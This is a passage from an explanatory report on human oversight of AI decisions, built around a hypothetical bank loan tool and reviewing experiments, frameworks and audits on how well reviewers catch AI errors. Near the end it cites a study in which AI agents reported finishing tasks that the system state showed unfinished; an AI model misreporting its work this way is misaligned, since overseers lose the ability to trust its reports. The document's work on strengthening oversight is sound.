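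On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to show with 95% confidence that accuracy with human review would reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the researchers' selection criterion without sending every case to review.

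Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would come out right, without testing any clinicians. The Sonnet 5 arrangement would still qualify at 67.7%, but the GPT-5.4 arrangement would need at least 80.5%. A fixed figure is optimistic because the doubtful cases may be hard for people too.

Selecting which cases people review can make them less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify galaxy images that an AI system had passed on to them. Those who received mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who received a balanced mix, possibly because they doubted that the same answer could be right so often. A loan reviewer who receives almost only wrongful refusals might similarly start to uphold some of them.

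Better selection cannot remove the need for human reviewers either. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that sorts patients' drug regimens into successive lines of treatment. With its selection method, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients to reduce the remaining error rate to 5%, which was 28% less work than selecting patients by the model's confidence. Even with perfect selection, they would have had to review 29.8%.

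### When reviewers lose skill

The detection model also applies when a reviewer gets help from another program. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. The loan reviewer's d′ of 2.05 has a square of 4.2. If the bank adds a program that marks suspicious payslips and has a d′ of 2, the sum is 8.2, so the combined d′ is 2.87. At the same 2% false override rate, the reviewer would catch 79% of the errors instead of 50%. The gain is smaller if the program and the reviewer detect the same things, or if the reviewer defers to the program.

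But people who rely on such a program get less practice at finding errors themselves. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for by weighing its cost against the harm from errors. With a weak checking program, the organisation keeps all routine practice, and staff catch 86.8% of errors while the program works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong program, the organisation drops routine practice entirely, and staff catch 99.3% of errors while the program works but only 21.5% when it first fails. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods.

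The loan reviewer's skill could fade in the same way. In one example, Gan and Gan measure ability in squared d′ and assume that untrained people score 0.25. Trained staff lose 10% of their ability above that level in each period without practice. At that rate, the loan reviewer working without the program would catch 33% of errors after five periods, instead of 50%. If the false override rate stayed at 2%, the break-even error rate would rise from 3.8% to 5.7%. Reviewing a tool that errs in 5% of cases would then increase wrong decisions from 500 to 526.

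These results come from a model with a hypothetical rate of skill loss. The closest real evidence that Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the drop.

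Retraining staff after a failure comes too late for the decisions they must make before it takes effect. If new training takes four periods to have any effect and skill fades by 10% per period, staff must begin with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times, the ability they need. The bank would have to pay for that extra 37% while the program is still working well and the practice seems least necessary.

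## What experiments show about people who check AI output

Experiments give some idea of how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. But few resemble work in a lending department, and many test people who get an AI system's advice and then decide for themselves, which isn't quite the same as approving a finished decision.

### People and AI together, 2020 to 2023

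*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. This gave 370 comparisons on tasks including image classification and writing. The paper puts them on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

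People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This gap was slightly larger when the task was to choose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan (g = −0.27).

These averages combine opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less often than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro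 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

The split supports Green's objection to asking staff to check algorithms that predict better than they do. A bank that buys a loan tool because it is more accurate than the bank's employees is in the group where human involvement usually did harm.

The results varied greatly between experiments, and in nearly all of them the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But if the split still holds, better AI makes human review less useful, because it moves more tasks into the group where the AI does better alone.

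### Explanations and feedback

Developers often add explanations or confidence scores to help people judge an output, but neither made a significant difference on average in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, had no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on the correct answer after each case.

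| Conditions in the experiment | Comparisons | g against the better of human or AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A plausible reading is that an explanation sounds convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people learn to tell right answers from wrong ones only by finding out how the cases ended. But the evidence is correlational, because none of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Participants who got feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to learn. Only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and the interval for them includes zero. Berger and colleagues say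 that experiments must vary feedback directly before anyone can draw causal conclusions.

Feedback may also help by teaching people to defer to a good AI system, which improves results without making them better at spotting the system's mistakes. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants gradually came to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. In an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. The model's step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning may help because it contains specific claims that a radiologist can compare with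 the scan.

After a loan reviewer confirms a refusal, the case leaves the queue, and normally nobody tells the reviewer if the refusal was wrong.

### Lending professionals with a fair or a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the loan example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

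The researchers had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. In the lending version, applicants received money that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back, and in the hiring version, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among other facts, and a "fair" model left those two out. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one model's grades and explanations, and earned money based on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

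The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, rather than automation bias.

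Even the AI's weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. A person can therefore distrust a system and ignore most of its advice, but still pass on its bias.

This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The professionals had been explicitly warned and were fully free to disagree with the AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

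The experiment tested whether people follow advice, not whether they can find errors. The professionals chose between strangers based on six characteristics and had no payslip or other document to check, so a reviewer with the applicant's file might do better.

### Which errors people catch

An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, comes closer to the task of checking an AI's reading of a document. They showed 2,784 American online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. They scored the workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

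Workers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, but their success depended heavily on the type of error:

- They caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table.
- They caught 31% of figures that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of each screen.

In another table, the figure was correct, but workers had to know an accounting distinction to recognise this. Only 21% accepted it, a false override rate of 79%.

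A single catch rate can therefore hide which kinds of error a reviewer misses. A loan reviewer might notice most misread payslips but miss most cases where the tool counts a one-off bonus as regular income.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference vanished once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

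A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. But workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts. This isn't enough reason for a bank to hire sceptics, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious workers, and the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. With a tool that errs in 3% of cases, the same suspicion could do more harm than good. Only 1,230 workers had completed the survey on attitudes, and sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways.

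### Does training help?

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people with university experience from nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

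In the easier rounds, where the picture alone was enough to determine the answer, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the AI's advice was right. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 18% and 8%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is probably too strong. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so participants kept their answers after roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Many of them had probably already answered correctly. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their answers for reasons other than distrust.

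The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but training may not be the cause. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI. Cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference in following wrong advice. The experiment could not test whether people miss a problem because the AI does not flag it.

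### Physicians and language models

Trials with physicians test expert reviewers on tasks that current language models do well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

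The physicians gained almost nothing from using an AI that performed much better than they did. The trial did not measure why. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The result is not universal. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

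Other researchers planted errors to see whether physicians would notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations, and their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

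These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those three was about twice the average loss. The course did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group and no group without AI, so it does not show whether the course helped or how physicians would have done without advice.

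A newer trial was more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

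The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families, so physicians received a second opinion on each recommendation as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Planted errors may also be easier for models to detect than the errors other models make naturally. If all the models share a gap in their knowledge, the light will be green for an incorrect recommendation.

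All of these trials used written cases, where no patient could come to harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared clinical notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. An automatic classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that physicians simply copied the chatbot's assessments. But this comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians caught.

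### Breast screening divides the work differently

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, as Sánchez also reports.

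In this trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University. Mammograms scored as low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those scored as high risk went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports.

In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI saved work by reserving the second reader for the women most likely to have cancer. It did not propose a verdict for someone to approve. A bank that copied this arrangement would have one employee read every application and a second employee read the suspicious ones. The trial is therefore weak support for letting a bank's tool decide every application while a reviewer clicks "confirm".

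MASAI also had no group screened by AI alone, so although it shows that screening with AI improved on two radiologists, it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04), and so did AI alone (0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04). These ratios don't cover false alarms, where a radiologist might add more.

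The results of laboratory studies of mammography look much worse. In one study that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated a test set of 40 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In another study, ten British screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

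Both sets of results can be true. The laboratory researchers made AI errors common so that they could study them. If such errors are rare in real screening, the extra cancers the AI helps find can outnumber those it leads radiologists to miss. The women whose cancers the AI fails to flag may still be worse off than if radiologists had worked without AI, and a favourable average would not show this harm.

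### How programmers oversee software agents

Experiments assign people to check outputs, but at work people choose how much to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2025 about software agents. These are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks using tools. The programmers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched the agent in real time, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

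The programmers put much of their effort into preventing errors. They divided work into small pieces, wrote detailed specifications and barred AI agents from certain actions, such as deleting files. Reviewing was harder because the agents produced a great deal of code, the programmers found it slower to understand than their own, and every correction could change other parts and require another full review.

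Some programmers did read every line, especially when the code had to fit into a larger system. But the programmers interviewed commonly took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when working on something unfamiliar. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

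Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is the most worrying shortcut, because it reduces scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. Relying on tests is more defensible, since they check the code's behaviour independently of the agent's account, but only if somebody has checked the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible workload, not laziness. Their interviews do not show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 programmers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Practices may also differ where agents work for hours on larger tasks.

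### When checking helped and when it did not

Checking tended to help when the person knew something that the AI did not. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall could still improve its output by correcting only the few errors he or she can recognise with confidence. In practice, people seem to be bad at limiting themselves to those errors, which would explain why they so often made results worse when the AI was more accurate than they were.

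It also helped when the person could quickly and easily compare the output with something outside it. A worker can look up a number in a table, and a radiologist can look at a marked area, but checking a diagnosis takes almost the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI helped clinicians find cancers but not reason through complex cases. This fits the annotation experiment, where people caught wrong digits far more often than misapplied definitions, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

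Dividing work sensibly between people and AI may matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval included zero (−0.42 to 0.87), so the breast screening trial remains much stronger evidence for this approach.

Telling people to be careful was less effective. A warning about discrimination did not make professionals less likely to follow the biased AI, and a course on AI did not stop physicians from accepting the AI's errors. Explanations did not reliably help without feedback, and a small bonus did not help at all. The traffic light may have worked better because it showed people which cases needed attention.

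In everyday use, people may well catch a smaller share of the AI's errors than in these experiments, and wrongly override it less often, because errors are rarer. Researchers planted errors in 30% to 57% of the cases in several of the experiments, whereas the loan tool errs in about 3% of cases.

The most promising task for the loan reviewer is the narrow one of comparing the income on a payslip with the figure the tool read from it. The reviewer can see both numbers and needs no special expertise to notice a difference. To judge whether a refusal is right overall, the same person would have to redo the tool's work, usually with too little time to do it properly and without ever finding out whether the refusal was right.

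## Setting up human oversight and testing whether it works

A bank has to decide what its loan reviewers should achieve before it gives them a narrow task, such as comparing each payslip with the income figure that the tool read from it. The goal determines which people the bank needs and what a test of their work should measure.

### Choosing a goal and placing people

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three goals for human oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

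- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The loan tool might pass on every payslip it cannot read.
- Error detection: a person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so the person must leave correct outputs in place as well as overturn wrong ones.

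For handover, the bank would measure how many unreadable payslips the tool passes on and how well staff decide those cases. For error detection, it would measure the catch rate. For synergy, it would have to count all the wrong decisions left after review and compare that number with how many the tool and the staff would each make alone. A bank that measured only the catch rate would not notice if its reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected.

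Gaube and colleagues also recommend at least three layers of oversight, because some problems only show up in data gathered over days or weeks. For the loan tool, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Person | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reviewer | Individual decisions, with the payslip beside the tool's income figure | Overturn the decision |
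| Systemic | An analyst who works with the developer | Weekly error and refusal rates for different groups of applicants | Have the tool retrained, or stop using it for one type of case |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints, and problems that the reviewer and analyst report | Suspend the tool, or require the developer to fix it |

People in every layer go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also intervene by passing a problem to another layer. For example, a reviewer who keeps finding misread payslips from one employer cannot retrain the tool but can alert the analyst.

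The framework includes a template for recording all this. In one worked example, an AI system scores job applicants on recorded video interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager sees a warning about transcript errors and can ignore the score, while a technician looks for shifts in scores between groups. When the researchers filled in the template, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They completed it for four uses of AI but did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

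### Four conditions an overseer must meet

A person with a place in the table may still be unable to do the job. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an overseer is effective only if he or she meets four conditions. Each could fail at the bank:

- Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. The reviewer lacks it if the refusal letter goes out before anyone can overturn the refusal. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option".
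- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what an intervention would do. The reviewer lacks it if the screen displays "income too low" but not the payslip.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A reviewer may lose it after six hours of almost identical decisions, when attention drifts however hard the person tries.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A reviewer who earns a bonus for every case closed may see a doubtful refusal and confirm it anyway.

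Fixing one condition can damage another. If the bank makes reviewers justify each override in writing, they may pay more attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who don't expect to have a good explanation may leave an output alone even when they doubt it. Combining jobs can also create conflicting incentives. A loan officer with a sales target is a poor choice to look for wrongful approvals, since each one found counts against the target.

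Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions sufficient for moral responsibility. A reviewer who had no payslip to check therefore does not deserve blame for missing the error, even if the bank's records name them as the person in charge.

In their definitions, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. As a result, the conditions are more useful for explaining why an arrangement will fail than for proving that it will work.

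### Building distrust into the institution

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that some overseers will fail and asks how an organisation can limit the damage. He separates first-degree overseers, who can influence the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards through reviews, audits or appeals. At Meta, for example, a moderator who decides whether to remove a post is a first-degree overseer, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is second-degree. Laux and Baum later developed this distinction into the constitutive and corrective roles.

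The taxonomy also includes people a bank might not think of as overseers, such as whoever sets the risk level at which the tool refuses a loan. That choice influences every later decision. Laux would decide case by case whether developers count as first-degree overseers.

Both kinds of overseer can lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A loan reviewer may not understand a seasonal worker's payslip, or may gain from working too fast. An outside auditor may lack the statistical training to find a pattern in thousands of decisions, or may be lenient with the bank to win another contract.

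Laux takes his remedy from democratic theory. Courts, elections and the separation of powers all assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and this gives citizens a reason to trust the government. He proposes six principles for human oversight:

- Justification: the organisation explains why it uses the system and provides evidence that its overseers are competent.
- Periodic mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not become too close to the organisation they audit.
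- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which limits the influence of any one person's bias or bad motives.
- Limited powers: no oversight body can expand its role unchecked, and comparably skilled bodies can check each other.
- Accountability: people can appeal against decisions or take the organisation to court.
- Transparency: the organisation publishes how its oversight works, whether the overseers themselves rely on AI, and how they performed in tests.

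These principles can conflict. Rotation may remove an auditor who has just learned how the tool works, so Laux would combine rotation with a minimum level of competence. He also doubts that the AI Act's rule requiring two people to confirm a biometric match will improve their judgment, because two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their views. A second person may still help against carelessness or corruption.

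Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence. He wrote them mainly for public institutions, where citizens have a claim to know how officials make decisions. A private bank could easily rotate its auditors, but it would have little reason to publish embarrassing test results unless someone required it to.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of overseers. The right-hand column applies them to the loan tool.

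| Subject | Mistaken assumption | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will operate only in expected conditions | A large employer changes the layout of its payslips |
| | The system will hand unusual cases to a person | The tool misreads the new layout and passes nothing on |
| People and technology | Automation does not influence human judgment | A reviewer who sees "refused" looks for reasons to refuse |
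| | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The reviewer confirms every refusal unread |
| | Overseers have the authority to decide | A manager challenges every override |
| | People and machines together do better | The reviewer spoils more decisions than he or she corrects |
| | Overseers have the means to override | The software takes so long to record an override that reviewers give up |
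| | Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A clear reason makes a wrong refusal convincing |
| | Oversight can make up for a poor system | The bank cuts back on testing because it has reviewers |
| People | Overseers know what to do | Nobody has told them whether a one-off bonus counts as income |
| | Overseers are able to do it | They have three seconds per case |
| | Overseers have fitting intentions | Their pay depends on speed |

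The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a real case. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART that rated people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating, and the EDPS presents this as automation bias. The evidence for that is rather weak, because officers may have had good reasons to agree with the tool, and the EDPS cites concerns about over-reliance rather than a count of wrong ratings that officers accepted. Its practical advice is still sound. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions.

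The Ofqual case shows how experts can be involved but have no power. In 2020, Ofqual, a British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, though this is not an error rate, since teachers can be wrong too. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

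In other cases, staff had formal power to oversee a system but little opportunity or incentive to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

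Several of the EDPS's recommendations follow from these cases. Organisations should give overseers enough time, protect them from retaliation when they override the system, and train them on examples of its failures. Staff can record their own judgment before they see the output, which makes it easier to tell whether the system influences them. For the loan tool, this would take a lot of time because the reviewer would have to work through each application from the beginning.

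The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much overseers rely on the system. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, though that rate alone does not prove that they were deferring to the tool.

If an organisation cannot review everything, it can review a sample. But the EDPS points out that harm may already have happened before the review, and that people outside the sample get no protection. It suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, while still covering different groups. A second person can review the same case, either after the first or in parallel without knowing the first person's answer. Working in parallel keeps the two judgments more independent but doubles the work.

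### Limits and checkpoints for AI agents

Most of these measures are designed for systems that produce separate decisions for people to inspect. An AI agent may instead take hundreds of small steps towards a goal. Suppose the bank replaces its tool with an agent that also writes to applicants, requests missing documents and closes incomplete applications. The agent would save little work if staff had to approve every message, but staff who read only a monthly summary would find problems too late.

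Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people do more of the work before the agent starts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- Purposes, such as helping applicants complete their files quickly and accurately.
- Boundaries on what the agent may do. It may ask an applicant for a payslip, for instance, but may never contact the employer.
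- Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as making allowance for people with irregular work.
- Escalation triggers, which return control to a person. The agent might have to stop when two documents contradict each other, or when it closes an unusually large share of applications from one group.

Once the agenda is written, something has to make the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build restrictions into the way it makes decisions, or add outside controls such as limited access to other software and monitors that halt it. After each run, the person in charge inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

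Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about mentoring but never wrote that down, and no single refusal would have shown her that she had left it out.

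This example also shows that anticipatory oversight can miss problems nobody foresaw. The research leader can add a rule about students for the following week, but some students have already lost their meetings. An escalation trigger helps only if someone anticipated that kind of problem or if the agent recognises that a situation is new. The bank's agent might close applications after two days without a reply, and many seasonal workers might lose their chance of a loan before anyone realises that they often reply late.

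Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete, so they rely on repeated inspection. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. The inspector also can't rely on the agent's account alone. They cite a study in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The bank's staff should therefore check which messages the agent actually sent and which files it closed.

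Baum and colleagues' proposal is philosophical, and they did not test it on a working agent. They developed it for a single person supervising one or more agents and say it needs further work before it covers an institution, so a bank could not adopt it unchanged. They also argue that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot meet the requirements for this kind of oversight.

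### Checklists and experiments

An oversight arrangement can look good on paper and still fail, so it needs to be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor checks whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

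Checklists require few resources, but an organisation can satisfy every item without catching many errors. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan would have met the training requirement, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Experiments measure performance directly, but they require expertise in running studies with human participants. Their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Both methods are also hard to apply to goals such as fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

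Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. For the bank, the checklist is most useful as a first step, because an experiment is unnecessary if the reviewer cannot see the payslip or overturn a refusal. If the arrangement passes the checklist, the bank still has to test whether it works.

European law leaves much of this open. A guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), explains the AI Act's oversight requirements to companies and lists "forced error" as an awareness measure, but the guide isn't binding. The European standard that should cover human oversight was still in development when AESIA revised the guide in December 2025. While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight in high-risk uses. In such a trial, the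 bank could randomly assign reviewers to two versions of a screen and compare the results.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Measuring a catch rate with natural errors takes a lot of checking because they are rare. If the loan tool errs in 3% of cases, an auditor would have to check about 2,000 outputs to find 60 errors. The bank can instead plant errors by attaching wrong outputs to applications for which it already knows the right decision. It mixes these into the reviewers' normal queue and counts how many the reviewers overturn. It should use fictional applicants or block the outputs from taking effect, so that a missed error never harms a customer.

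X-ray screening already uses a version of this, called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells them whether they caught or missed each one. So the test also gives them the feedback that loan reviewers normally lack. The EDPS recommends such exercises to keep overseers alert but gives no figures for how much they help.

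Suppose the bank's reviewers catch 30 of 60 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 50%, but they may have been lucky or unlucky. The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary if the bank repeated the test, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

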